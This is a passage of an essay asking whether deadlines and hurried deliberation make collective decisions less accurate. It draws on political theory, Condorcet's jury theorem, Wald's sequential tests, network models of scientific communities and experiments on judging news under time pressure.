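Habermas doubts that whether an answer is right can be neatly separated from whether people accept it. How much water is left in a town's wells does not depend on anyone's agreement, but he thinks that successfully justifying a rule of justice means convincing everyone concerned that it serves their interests equally. If so, a deadline that stops people from convincing one another both lowers their acceptance of the answer and removes part of the test of whether it is just. His discourse principle, however,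 concerns what people could agree to, so a rule may be right before they have finished discussing it, though they have less reason to be sure that it is.

This also answers Estlund's charge that Habermas is a political nihilist, someone who thinks no standards exist for judging political decisions. If the charge were true, it would be pointless to ask how accurate those decisions are. Trejo-Mathys replies that Estlund quotes selectively, and that a few lines before the quoted passage Habermas says no legal order can be legitimate if it contradicts basic moral principles. The reply is convincing, so a follower of Habermas can consistently say that a hurried parliament got something wrong.

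### Mistakes that more discussion may not correct

All these arguments assume that deliberation corrects errors. The philosopher Miguel Egler objects that it may fail to correct a whole class of them. He imagines a group setting a country's immigration quota. A careful reading of the evidence would show that immigrants benefit the economy. The members sincerely think well of immigrants, but they have implicit biases (they rely on stereotypes without realising it), so they misread the evidence. They discuss it, continue to misread it and cut the quota, just as they would have done in an immediate vote.

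Discussion can weaken some biases, for instance by bringing up people who don't fit the stereotype. But Egler argues that implicit biases have different causes, so a remedy for one may do nothing for another. In experiments, participants associated male and female professors equally with being smart, but they tended to attribute a man's success to his being smart and a woman's to her hard work. Telling these participants that female professors are smart would not help, because they already think so. Egler expects that changing this pattern of explanation would take a long and dedicated effort, which ordinary political discussion does not provide.

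If Egler is right, deliberation has smaller benefits than its defenders suggest, but this doesn't show that haste does harm. If a month of debate corrects a bias no better than a day does, that bias gives no reason to wait. Haste would do harm by leaving in place the biases that discussion can correct, because people need time to hear an unfamiliar point of view and take it seriously. The objection also proves less than Egler claims, because deliberation could fail against one class of biases and still beat an immediate vote overall, provided it corrects other mistakes and doesn't add too many of its own. Egler acknowledges that there is little direct evidence on how group discussion affects implicit attitudes.

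### Whether acceleration makes decisions worse or only less democratic

The political theorist William Scheuerman argues that legislatures lose ground to executives as society accelerates. Hundreds of legislators have to hear evidence, bargain and vote on general laws that they expect to last, while a minister can sign an order in an afternoon. When markets or security threats change faster than a bill can pass, legislators tend to give the executive discretion, or they find that it has already acted.

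This reduces the influence of legislatures, and it reduces legitimacy if citizens have less say over executives than over their representatives. It also reduces accuracy if executives make more mistakes than legislatures. A minister who consults fewer people may miss an objection, but she may also have better access to experts and the latest figures. Finding out would require comparing how well executives and legislatures decide similar questions, which emergency laws make possible to a limited extent.

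Hartmut Rosa worries that institutions change at different speeds. Firms and engineers can speed up their work more easily than citizens can speed up an argument, so politics has less time for each decision. But each decision may need more time. Jezierska reports that Habermas thinks rules in a diverse society have to withstand a wider range of objections than rules in a homogeneous one.

Rosa comes closer than Scheuerman to describing a loss of accuracy, because a parliament that regulates a technology as it was three years ago is working from false premises. But the slowness of the debate is part of the cause. When facts change quickly, a long discussion can produce a well-argued answer to a question that has since changed, and a shorter one might have been more accurate. Rosa's diagnosis therefore gives some support both to slowing society down and to speeding politics up.

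Jonathan White, who defends a slower politics, is more concerned with how urgency affects the losing side. In *In the Long Run* (2024), he connects democracy's ability to correct itself with the belief that the future is open. Losing an election is tolerable if there will be another one. When people think that a problem such as climate change is approaching a point of no return, they have less reason to accept defeat, because the next election may come too late.

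White in effect describes what happens when people stop believing Habermas's claim that a decision is temporary. The decision first loses legitimacy, because the minority no longer regards it as an interim result. Accuracy may suffer later, if people stop gathering evidence for an argument they don't expect to have again. Slowing down helps only if the urgency is exaggerated. If a coastal town will flood next winter, debating the sea wall until the following spring won't restore the losing side's patience.

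Michael Saward replies to theorists of acceleration that people can design institutions to be quick or slow, which suggests a way to combine quick and slow procedures. A law could let a minister restrict water use immediately, but require her to publish the evidence within a week and end the restriction after two months unless the council votes to keep it. The minister would act quickly, and the losing side would know when it could reopen the question. Such a law would answer much of Scheuerman's complaint and some of White's.

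Saward shows that slow deliberation and prompt action can be compatible, but not that any particular design keeps decisions accurate. Two months may be too short for engineers to measure how much water the restriction saved, or long enough for farmers to lose a harvest to an unnecessary rule. Whoever drafts the law has to set the period, and the right length depends on how quickly further evidence and argument would improve the decision and how much harm would build up in the meantime.

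## What waiting gains and costs, in numbers

Invented numbers can show what another day of argument is worth to the council of the drought-stricken town, which must either flood a valley for a reservoir or ration water. Suppose that one of these options is right and that, at the start, each is equally likely to be. Each day an engineer sends in one report, which has a 60% chance of favouring the right option, whatever the other reports say. The council follows the majority of the reports it has.

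After one report it is right 60% of the time. After three, it is right if all three point the right way (0.6³, or 21.6%) or if exactly two do (3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%), which makes 64.8%. For any odd number of reports *n*, each right with probability *p*, the chance that the majority is right is

P(*n*) = the sum, for *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, of C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

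where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* reports out of *n*. With five reports the answer is 68.3%, with seven 71.0%, with nine 73.3% and with eleven 75.3%. Even numbers add nothing. A second report either agrees with the first or produces a tie, and if the council then tosses a coin it is right 60% of the time, as before.

Each pair of reports helps less than the last. Two more reports can change the decision only if one side leads by a single report and both new reports favor the other side, and such narrow leads become rarer as reports accumulate. To be right 99% of the time, the council would have to wait about 130 days.

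The same formula works for people. If eleven citizens each have a 60% chance of being right and vote independently, their majority is right 75.3% of the time. This is an example of the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its two premises as that voters' chances of being right are independent, and that all have the same chance, which is better than half. If both hold, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100%. The theorem doesn't involve time, which matters in the example only because the reports arrive one a day.

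### What a day costs

If the right choice is worth 100 to the town and the wrong one 0, the value of a decision is 100 times the chance that it is right, minus the value of the crops lost over the days of delay.

| Days of reports | Chance of being right | Value if a day costs 1.5 | Value if a day costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 58.5 | 57.0 |
| 3 | 64.8% | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| 5 | 68.3% | 60.8 | 53.3 |
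| 7 | 71.0% | 60.5 | 50.0 |
| 9 | 73.3% | 59.8 | 46.3 |
| 11 | 75.3% | 58.8 | 42.3 |

If each day of waiting subtracts 1.5 from a decision's value, the council should stop after five reports. If each day subtracts 3, one report is enough. In the second case, the eleven-day decision is right far more often than the one-day decision but is much worse for the town. It is even worse than tossing a coin on the first morning, which is worth 50. A less accurate decision can therefore be better, and the council can know this before it learns which choice was right. In the table, each day subtracts the same amount, but in a growing epidemic, as in the spring of 2020, each day of delay can do more harm than the one before.

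Faster evidence can justify a longer debate because the council learns more from each day of waiting. If two reports arrive each day instead of one, and the penalty for each day of delay stays at 1.5, the best number of reports rises from 5 to 15. The council then decides after seven and a half days instead of five, and it is right 78.7% of the time.

### Stopping when one side is far enough ahead

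Waiting a fixed number of days can waste time, because if the first three of five reports agree, the last two cannot change the majority. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out an alternative during the Second World War. In *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945), he proposed collecting evidence until the total was strong enough to choose, with the investigator deciding beforehand what risks of error to accept. The method was so useful for developing military equipment that the American government restricted its circulation under the Espionage Act.

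In the drought example, the council could stop as soon as one side leads by two reports. In each pair of days, both reports are right 36% of the time and both are wrong 16% of the time. Otherwise they cancel out and the council starts again. It therefore decides correctly 36 times out of 52, or 69.2% of the time, after 3.8 days on average. That is slightly more accurate than a fixed five reports and more than a day quicker. Subtracting 1.5 points for each day of waiting gives a score of 63.5, compared with 60.8 for the fixed five. Waiting for a lead of three would score slightly higher, at 64.9, but would take about eight days on average.

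Chan and Suen (2012), in *Does Majority Rule Produce Hasty Decisions?*, cite a 1948 proof that Wald's test needs fewer observations on average than any other equally reliable test. *An Information Theoretic Analysis of Sequential Decision-Making* (2015) shows that the chance that the test's verdict is right doesn't depend on when the test ends. A council that stops on day 2 with a lead of two is right 69.2% of the time, and so is one that stops on day 12 with the same lead. The first council finished sooner because its evidence happened to be one-sided. So haste doesn't necessarily make a decision less accurate, at least where the people deciding are free to continue when the evidence is mixed.

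A forced decision takes away that freedom. If the council waits for a lead of two, 23% of disputes are still open after four days and 11% after six. If there is a deadline, the council should accept a smaller lead as the date approaches. Calculating backwards from the last day, at 1.5 a day, shows that it should require a lead of three while five or more days remain, two with two to four days left, and one with a single day left. Under this rule, late decisions will on average be less reliable than early ones.

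In *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules*, Bhatt, Gehrlein and Valkanova (2026) derive a similar pattern for elections in which votes arrive gradually before a fixed deadline. The lead needed to stop the vote falls to zero on the last day. It also depends on turnout, because the same lead is harder to overturn when few voters remain. They tested an approximate version of the rule on referendums in Polkadot, an organisation whose members vote over a blockchain. With a 2% error tolerance, it would have settled the median referendum on day 11 of 28, and fewer than 2% of its decisions would have differed from the outcome at the deadline. "Error" here means departing from what the majority wants, so the rule saves time in finding out what voters prefer, even if they prefer a bad proposal.

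People don't follow Wald's rule exactly. Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues (2022), in *Individual and Collective Information Acquisition*, paid 254 participants $2 for correctly guessing which of two states was true and charged them 40 cents for each minute of evidence. A display showed the current probability of each state, so participants did not have to calculate it. The best policy was to stop once either state reached 81%. People deciding alone stopped at 77% on average, and they accepted weaker evidence the longer they had waited, although the experiment had no deadline that would have made this sensible. Those who had to fix the time in advance bought too much evidence, averaging 42 seconds when 30 would have been best. People still earned more when they could decide when to stop as the evidence came in than when they had to fix the time in advance.

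Groups of three that needed two votes to decide stopped after 23 seconds with 73% accuracy, while groups that needed all three votes took 47 seconds and reached 82%. The voting rule should have made no difference, because members saw the same evidence and shared the same payoff. Reshidi and colleagues suggest that members may have hurried to vote before the other two decided the outcome.

Chan and Suen describe another way a group can rush, when its members differ in patience and in what they want. Suppose one councillor leans towards rationing but would like more reports, while a very impatient colleague is ready to vote for the reservoir as soon as the evidence favours it. Waiting is then risky for the first councillor, so she votes for rationing now, and her haste gives others a reason to hurry too. In their model, one extremely impatient member can make deliberation under majority rule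 end almost at once. Requiring a larger majority prevents this, but the group then sometimes deliberates too long.

### Eleven voices and one source

All these figures assume that the reports are independent. Suppose instead there is an even chance that all eleven engineers are repeating a single source. Each engineer is still right 60% of the time, but if they are repeating one source, eleven reports contain no more information than one, and the majority is also right only 60% of the time. Overall accuracy is then 67.7%, halfway between 60% and the 75.3% for independent reports. The council has waited eleven days and is less accurate than it would have been with five independent reports.

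The errors are correlated because people rely on the same source or copy one another, which also makes agreement misleading. If eleven reports were independent, a unanimous verdict would be right 98.9% of the time. If there is an even chance that the reports were copied, unanimity nearly always results from copying, and a unanimous verdict is right about 60% of the time. A council that doesn't know about the common source will be most confident in unanimous verdicts, even though they give it the least reason for confidence.

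The even chance of copying halves what each new pair of reports adds. Going from one report to three now gains 2.4 points, while waiting two days loses 3, so the council should act on the first report. Copying is therefore a reason to act sooner if the extra time only brings more of the same, but more time is valuable if somebody uses it to find a source that the others have not relied on.

Shared sources can limit a group's accuracy even when nobody copies anybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that voters usually see much of the same evidence, which is sometimes misleading. Suppose that in three droughts out of four the visible evidence is good and each engineer is right 70% of the time, while in the fourth it misleads and each is right 30% of the time. On average, an engineer is still right 60% of the time. But as the number of engineers grows, the majority becomes almost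 certainly right in the first kind of drought and almost certainly wrong in the second, so its overall accuracy levels off at 75%. Condorcet's conclusion that a large majority is almost certainly right therefore fails for any group that has to work from a fixed and sometimes misleading body of evidence, however long it talks.

### When the council can change its mind

So far, a wrong choice has been permanent and worth nothing. Suppose instead that the council always discovers a mistake promptly and can switch at a loss of 20. The loss from a mistake is then 20 instead of 100, so the 4.8 points of accuracy gained by waiting for three reports instead of one are worth about 1. The two days of waiting still lose 3, at 1.5 a day, so the council should act on the first report. The same is true whenever the loss from switching is less than 62.5. If the council discovers only half of its mistakes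 and switches at a loss of 20, the average loss from a mistake is 60, so acting on the first report is still slightly better.

Often only one of the options is reversible. The council can ration this year and flood the valley next year, but once it floods the valley it cannot undo the decision. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) showed that keeping such a choice open has a value of its own, which economists call option value or quasi-option value.

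Suppose the right choice is worth 100 and the wrong one 0, and the first report puts the chance that the reservoir is right at 60%. If the council had to settle the question permanently today, flooding would be worth 60 on average and rationing 40. But if it rations for a year and by then knows which choice is right, it will get 100, minus whatever it loses by waiting. It should therefore ration first if it would lose less than 40, even though the evidence favours the reservoir. Under the definition in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997), this 40 is the option value, which is the expected value of choosing after learning the facts (100) minus that of the best choice made without them (60). Analysts miss it when they replace an uncertain future with its average.

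Waiting has this value only if the council will know more next year and can still act on what it learns, as Fisher's analysis shows. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote Arrow and Fisher's view that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, which one then weighs against the costs as usual. An irreversible action can therefore still be justified. If the year of rationing would cost 50, for example, the council should flood the valley now.

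### Evidence that comes from acting, and from talking

In the drought example, reports arrive whether or not the council acts, but some evidence comes only from acting. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where companies may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough to sell. In such cases, the argument for keeping options open can become an argument for doing at least a little, because nobody learns anything by holding back. How much action is needed is a practical question. The council might learn how much water rationing saves by trying it in one district. Britain's choice of vaccine schedule was partly like this, since doctors would have learned little about how long one dose lasts if they had kept the shorter gap.

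The engineers in the example also never speak to one another. In a real debate people change their minds, which can make each of them more accurate but also make their errors more alike. Suppose eleven citizens who are each right 60% of the time talk before voting, and that talking creates a 50% chance that they all follow one person. If talking also makes each of them right 70% of the time, the majority's accuracy rises from 75.3% to 81.1%. If it raises their individual accuracy only to 65%, the majority is right 75.1% of the time, so talking hasn't helped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the hopeful view that deliberation usually improves people's judgement, but acknowledges that misleading evidence and the influence of bad opinion leaders can also spread through a group. Simple arithmetic isn't enough to predict which effect will be larger, because that depends on who listens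 to whom and how quickly they are persuaded.

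## Models of groups that learn from one another

When members of a group talk to one another, they influence both what they believe and what evidence they collect next. Once everyone agrees, they may stop testing the alternative. The philosopher Kevin Zollman used a computer model to show that, for this reason, scientists sometimes do better as a group when they know less about their colleagues' results (*The communication structure of epistemic communities*, 2007).

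### How good communication can end a search too early

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the model with an example of ten doctors who treat the same disease. They all know that the old drug cures 50% of patients. A new drug cures 50.1%, but the doctors know only that its rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. Each doctor starts with a random level of confidence that the new drug is better.

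In every round, each doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever drug she currently prefers. She then revises her confidence based on her own results and those of the colleagues she communicates with, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The simulation ends when all the doctors are almost certain that the new drug is better, or when all of them have gone back to the old one. They can't recover from the second outcome, because a doctor who prescribes only the old drug learns nothing about the new one.

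When the drugs are this similar, misleading results are common. The new drug should cure about 501 patients in 1,000, but in about one batch in six it will cure 485 or fewer. A batch with 485 cures lowers a doctor's confidence from 52% to 49%, which is enough to make her switch. If all ten doctors see every result, that batch pushes all of them towards the old drug. If they form a ring, in which each sees only her two neighbours' results besides her own, the batch reaches three doctors and the other seven continue as before.

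Zollman compared groups connected in a ring with fully connected groups and with arrangements in between. Groups with more connections agreed sooner but were more likely to agree on the worse option. In later work he called the remedy transient diversity, meaning disagreement that lasts long enough to stop people from dropping a good option too soon, but not so long that they never agree. Sparse communication or stubborn initial opinions can produce it. Concept Cartography's *transient diversity* quotes Zollman's warning that combining the two makes disagreement last too long and works less well than either alone.

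Extra connections speed up deliberation because each doctor hears about more results per round. They do harm by shortening the search for the better drug. If the hospital required two doctors to keep prescribing the new drug whatever they thought of it, all ten could share their results with much less risk of settling on the worse drug.

Zollman's best-known historical example is the stomach ulcer. According to lecture slides from the University of Washington, he claims that scientists might have discovered the bacterial cause of ulcers earlier if contrary evidence from a researcher named Palmer had spread more slowly. Later historical research weakens the example, because scientists seem to have abandoned the bacterial hypothesis before Palmer published.

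### How much the delay buys

Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with a wider range of settings and found that the advantage of sparse communication depends heavily on them. With ten doctors and 1,000 patients each, the ring was less than two percentage points more reliable if the new drug cured 51% of patients, and no more reliable if it cured 52.5%. The advantage was larger when each doctor saw fewer patients per round, and smaller when there were more doctors. It therefore appears mainly in small groups that have little data and face a hard problem.

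In the largest groups, the more reliable network was much slower. With 100 doctors and the original cure rates, the fully connected group settled on the better drug 99.12% of the time, after an average of 20 rounds. The ring did so every time, but took 1,977 rounds. If a round lasts a week, the fully connected group needs less than five months and the ring needs 38 years.

These figures describe groups that continue until they agree. A ring that had to vote in week 20 would usually still be divided, and Rosenstock and colleagues do not report how often its majority would be right. So the model gives little reason to restrict communication when a decision is forced. A group with plenty of time can sometimes become slightly more accurate by restricting communication, but it takes much longer to agree.

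Rosenstock and colleagues also find it odd to withhold data from people exactly when data are scarce. They would prefer that some researchers keep exploring the less popular option, or that more data be required before anyone accepts or rejects a theory. Both remedies let everybody see all the results.

*Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman's 2025 review of the field, accepts that diversity matters little when a problem is easy, and concludes that a network's structure has no simple relationship to its members' beliefs. Several experiments in which people search for good solutions have found that limiting information can help, but many of the models' larger predictions remain untested. Zollman also acknowledges that most ways of preserving diversity delay agreement, and that some tend to split a community into hostile camps.

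### A slow argument in front of an audience

A delay that helps scientists can harm the people waiting for their advice. In the 1950s, American tobacco companies publicised genuine studies that seemed to cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) added this strategy to Zollman's model. The policy makers in this version do no research, begin by doubting the new option, and listen to some of the scientists. A propagandist also sends them real results, but only those that favour the worse option. In many simulations, the scientists reached the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain of the opposite.

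Whether a longer scientific debate makes this worse depends on which influence is stronger. Weatherall and colleagues express the policy makers' average confidence in the better option, *B*, as

*B* in the next round = *Y*ₚ × *Y*ₛ × *B* in this round

where *Y*ₛ, the scientists' influence, is greater than 1 and *Y*ₚ, the propagandist's, is less than 1. Suppose that confidence starts at 25% and that *Y*ₛ is 1.10. If *Y*ₚ is 0.85, confidence falls to 18% after five rounds and 7% after twenty. If *Y*ₚ is 0.95, it rises to 31% and then 60%. More time is harmful in the first case and helpful in the second.

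The propagandist's influence depends largely on how many misleading results there are to choose from. When the better option worked 55% of the time and each study had only five trials, about 41% of studies would show it succeeding less than half the time, and policy makers did better if the scientists agreed quickly. When it worked 70% of the time and each study had twenty trials, only about 2% of studies would show this, and policy makers did better if the scientists took longer to agree.

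This finding concerns duration, but it doesn't support an early deadline, because the policy makers start out favouring the worse option and would usually choose it if they had to decide in the first round. They benefit more from larger studies and from consulting more of the scientists. Adding scientists can backfire if the policy makers still listen to the same number, because the propagandist then has more results to pick from. Weatherall and colleagues also found that a well-meaning journalist who always reports one result from each side slows the policy makers' acceptance of the better option.

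### Seeing choices without seeing reasons

Zollman's doctors see one another's data, but people often see only what others have chosen. Zollman's review illustrates this with a bag that contains mostly red or mostly blue marbles. People take turns drawing three marbles in private and announcing which colour they think is more common. Suppose the first three say red, and the fourth draws two blues and one red. The first speaker must have drawn at least two reds, which at least cancels out the fourth person's draw. The second and third would have said red unless they had drawn three blues, so their announcements add a little more support for red. The fourth person therefore sensibly says red, and the fifth never learns about the two blue marbles.

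In *Rational Groupthink*, Harel, Mossel and colleagues (2014) asked whether people would overcome this problem if they could choose repeatedly. Each day, everyone in their model receives a new piece of private evidence, makes a choice, and sees what everyone else chose. They all reason perfectly and want only to make the right choice that day.

The chance that a person working alone makes a mistake on day *t* eventually shrinks roughly in proportion to *e*^(−*rt*), where *r* depends on how informative the evidence is. If *n* people share all their evidence, it shrinks in proportion to *e*^(−*nrt*), so a group twice as large learns twice as fast. Harel and colleagues proved that if people see one another's choices but not one another's evidence, the chance of a mistake cannot shrink faster than *e*^(−*ct*), where *c* depends on the kind of evidence but not on the number of people. If the evidence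 is normally distributed, *c* is at most 4*r*, so four people who share their evidence will eventually make fewer mistakes than a million who see only one another's choices.

The cause is an early consensus that is wrong. Someone whose own evidence points the other way sees everybody else agreeing, assumes they have good reasons, and goes along with them, which strengthens the others' confidence. Harel and colleagues show that if such a consensus lasts long enough, every member's private evidence will almost certainly favour the right answer while all of them continue to choose the wrong one. Eventually somebody receives evidence strong enough to make her choose differently, and the group learns the truth. If a deadline forces a decision before then, the group can decide wrongly.

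The theorem is about the distant future, but most deadlines fall sooner, so Harel and colleagues also studied the first few days. They kept the total amount of evidence arriving each day fixed and divided it among larger and larger groups. If the members pooled their evidence, they would be right 84% of the time on the first day and 98% on the fourth. If the group is very large and members see only one another's choices, they will almost certainly repeat the first day's majority choice for the next three days. A rough calculation suggests that this choice is right 79% of the time, so waiting until the fourth day adds almost nothing to the majority's accuracy.

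*Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks* (Huang, Strack and Tamuz, 2021) extended the result to people who see only their neighbours' choices and who care about the future. In one example, each private signal is right 90% of the time. However the network is arranged, a thousand people learn no faster in the long run than ten who pool their evidence, so at least 99% of the information is wasted.

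These theorems concern whether people can pass on their reasons. They apply better to opinion polls or market prices than to a debate in which people explain themselves. But a hurried debate can come to resemble a poll if people have time to say which side they are on but not why.

### Speaking only to disagree

Even people who can explain their reasons may not bother to when they are already winning. Chingoma and Haret (2023), in *Deliberation as Evidence Disclosure*, give an example that fits the drought-stricken town. Suppose there are three equally good reasons for rationing and two for the reservoir. Two councillors each know a different reason for rationing. The third knows the remaining reason for rationing and both reasons for the reservoir.

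An immediate vote favours rationing, the correct choice, by two to one. The third councillor disagrees, so she explains her two reasons for the reservoir. Each of her colleagues now knows two reasons for the reservoir and one for rationing, and both change their minds. The council is now unanimous, so nobody sees a need to mention the three reasons for rationing.

In *Deliberation and epistemic democracy*, Ding and Pivato (2021) gave three conditions that together guarantee a discussion of this kind will reach the answer that full disclosure would have produced. The guarantee assumes that dissenters speak one at a time and everybody absorbs each point before the next. No two people may hold the same private evidence, at least one person's private evidence must be evenly balanced, and the public evidence must either start out balanced or leave somebody unconvinced. The guarantee doesn't cover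 the three councillors, because none of them has balanced private evidence.

If all the dissenters speak at once, the guarantee holds only if the public evidence starts out balanced, people with balanced private evidence keep quiet, and no more than four others take part. For example, one more argument for rationing might be enough to change the majority, but six people present one each before anybody reconsiders. The public evidence then swings so far towards rationing that people with unspoken reasons for the reservoir change sides without ever mentioning those reasons.

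Ding and Pivato say the two procedures differ in relative speed, because in the second, information arrives faster than people can absorb it. Of these models, theirs comes closest to isolating pace. In their model, a faster exchange is harmful when people have no chance to reconsider between arguments.

*You All Need to Hear This* (Bauer and Haret, 2026) shows that accuracy can also fall and then rise as a discussion continues. Suppose there are 100 relevant facts for a large town, of which 60 favour rationing and 40 favour the reservoir. Each resident learns the same odd number of facts, drawn at random, and supports whichever side has more of them. Before any discussion, the majority almost certainly favours rationing. The minority then reveals all 40 facts that favour the reservoir, and the effect depends on how many facts each resident already knew.

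| Facts each resident found beforehand | Immediate vote | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 or fewer | right | wrong | discussion has ended, still wrong |
| 41 to 63 | right | wrong | right |
| 69 to 79 | right | right | discussion has ended, still right |

In the first row, nobody can know more than 39 facts in favour of rationing, so the 40 on the other side persuade everyone. In the second row, a few residents still favour rationing after the first round, and they now have a reason to reveal all 60 facts on their side. A deadline after one round would make this group decide when it was wrong, although it would have been right earlier or later.

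Bauer and Haret think the first row is probably the most realistic. If so, moving the deadline in either direction does not address the underlying problem, which is that supporters of the leading option keep quiet. A chair could solve it by asking both sides for their reasons.

### Representatives and short deadlines

*The epistemic advantages of representative deliberation* (Berger, Singer and colleagues, July 2026) compares two ways of organising a discussion of fixed length. The model has 169 participants and 500 reasons. Each reason is a number whose sign shows which side it supports and whose size shows how strongly. The right answer is the side with the greater total strength across all 500 reasons. Each participant starts with seven reasons chosen at random.

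In a full discussion, one random participant states one random reason at each step, and everybody else adds it to their own reasons. In the two-stage process, the participants split into 13 groups, which talk separately for half the steps. Each group then gets a representative, who asks its members for their strongest reasons until she has seven. The 13 representatives talk to one another for the remaining steps. Berger and colleagues score each process by the share of its final participants whose reasons, added together, support the right side.

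They first assumed that nobody forgets anything and that the strengths of the reasons have a variance of 1. The two-stage process did about 4% better than full discussion with 5 steps and 0.7% better with 30. Full discussion first did better at 50 steps, and its advantage was 4.6% at 100 steps and 6.3% at 1,000.

The representatives do well in short discussions because they start from their groups' strongest reasons, whereas participants in a full discussion hear reasons at random. They do worse in long discussions because they never consider the weaker reasons they left out, which together can matter a great deal. Ignoring weak reasons matters less when a few reasons are far stronger than the rest. With a variance of 10, full discussion did not overtake the representatives until 200 steps, and with a variance of 100 it did not overtake them within 1,000.

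Which structure does better depends on how long the discussion lasts, and the result suggests that a group with a close deadline should delegate. But the comparison favours the representatives because the steps don't include the time they spend collecting their seven reasons. In a real five-step discussion, this could take longer than the discussion itself. Counting that time would reduce the 4% advantage and might eliminate it.

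The score also measures how often individual participants are right, while a council usually decides by majority vote. A rough calculation from the model's settings, with a variance of 1, suggests that before anyone speaks, an average participant is right about 54% of the time, but a majority vote of all 169 would be right about 78% of the time because many of their errors cancel out, as in Condorcet's jury theorem. Once everyone has heard the same five reasons, the average participant is right 55% of the time, but the majority only about 58%, because those reasons push all the votes in the same direction. A group with time for only five reasons would therefore do better to vote without talking. The participants would have to share roughly 300 reasons before their majority was as accurate as it had been at the start.

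Berger and colleagues then limited everyone's memory to seven reasons, which removed the advantage of full discussion. In one version, people who hear an eighth reason forget the weakest. Everyone then filters reasons much as the representatives do, so the two processes are equally accurate in long discussions, although representatives are still more accurate in short ones.

In the other version, people are more likely to forget reasons that contradict what they currently believe. They soon hold only reasons for their own side and stop changing their minds, usually within ten steps. No participant in a full discussion changed sides after step 90, so most of a 1,000-step discussion was wasted. Replacing the groups with representatives brought together a new mixture of reasons, and accuracy rose by about 2.3% over the next ten steps. With a variance of 1, the two-stage process was still 3.1%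 better than the full discussion at 1,000 steps. More time helped the full discussion in the first version only because participants could remember everything they heard.

### What a step corresponds to

A government cannot use any of these models to decide how many days to allow for a debate. Berger and colleagues state that the steps in their model do not measure clock time, and that 100 steps means only much more discussion than 5. Nobody knows whether a month of argument about vaccine doses is closer to 30 steps or to 1,000, and which procedure does better in the model depends on the number of steps. The model's participants also never lie or defer to people of higher status, and they all agree on how strong each reason is.

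Rosenstock and colleagues argue that such models show what could happen in a real community, and that a result deserves more confidence if it still holds when the model's settings change. The theorem about people who see only each other's choices does well by that standard, since it holds for many kinds of evidence and any number of people. But it assumes perfect reasoning, and researchers vary only the settings they thought to include.

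Seier, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL*, trained software agents to balance being right against agreeing with their neighbours. When agreement made up 80% of the reward, the pattern of which agents attended to which others best matched data from part of the social network Bluesky. At that level, agents in large online networks became much less accurate, while those in small networks modelled on hunter-gatherer camps lost less accuracy. The comparison with Bluesky tested only the pattern of attention, because the data don't record whether users' beliefs were true. Testing accuracy requires questions with known answers, and testing the effect of a deadline requires control over how long people have, which is much easier to arrange in a laboratory.

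## Experiments on time pressure and group judgement

Psychologists can measure how time pressure affects accuracy by setting exact deadlines and asking questions whose answers they already know. Many of their experiments test people judging alone rather than deliberating. These experiments are still relevant because a debate works badly if its participants cannot tell true claims from false ones, and a hurried debate gives them less time to do so.

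### Seven seconds with a headline

Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, asked whether thinking for longer makes people more accurate or only better at defending their own party. In the main experiment, about 600 people recruited online judged whether each of 16 headlines that had appeared on social media was accurate. Half were false. For each headline, they first answered within seven seconds while remembering a pattern of dots. Then they saw the headline again and answered with no time limit and no dots.

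In their second answers, people believed fewer of the false headlines and about as many of the true ones. The published coefficients imply that the odds of accepting a false headline fell by about a third. Extra time helped whether or not a headline suited the reader's party, and it did not widen the gap between the parties. In a preliminary test with 623 people and politically neutral headlines, people also told true from false better when they had time to think.

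Another 400 or so people answered only once, without a time limit. Compared with them, the people who had first answered in a hurry recovered fully on headlines that favoured their own party, but remained slightly worse at telling true from false on headlines that favoured the other party. The statistical evidence for this remaining difference is fairly weak (p = 0.037). If it is real, giving people time to reconsider does not entirely undo the harm of a rushed first judgement.

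The experiment combined a time limit with a memory task, so it cannot separate their effects. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) tested a time limit alone in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*. They showed 760 Americans 32 headlines each, half of them false, and paid five pence for every correct judgement. Half the participants had six seconds per headline and the rest had as long as they liked. Accuracy was 72.7% without the limit and 69.6% with it, a loss of about one headline in 32. The researchers' measure of how well people told true from false fell from 1.44 to 1.17 (the 95% interval for the drop was 0.18 to 0.34). Hurried participants made more mistakes about both true and false headlines, but their overall tendency to call a headline true hardly changed.

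Three percentage points is a small loss, but the time limit was mild. In a pilot without a limit, the median answer took 6.9 seconds, so the limit shortened a typical answer by only about a second. The loss is also small compared with what people can gain by combining their judgements. If three hurried readers were each right 69.6% of the time and made their mistakes independently, their majority would be right 77.9% of the time, more often than one reader with unlimited time. Real readers would gain less, because the same headlines tend to fool many of them.

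In *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026) ran their experiment in daily life rather than in a laboratory. For two weeks, 110 students at the University of Konstanz, most of them women, received three news items a day on their phones, soon after a German or British broadcaster had published them. Each item was the original text, a paraphrase or a false version that GPT-4 had just written. Sometimes the text disappeared after seven seconds, but the students could always take as long as they wanted to judge it.

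Students rated accuracy from 1 to 5. The reading limit raised the rating of false items by 0.22 points and made no significant difference to true ones, so the gap between true and false shrank by about a quarter, from 1.09 points to 0.82. Unlimited time to think afterwards evidently did not make up for too little time to read. However, students with the limit also had to judge from memory, while those without it could still see the text beside the questions.

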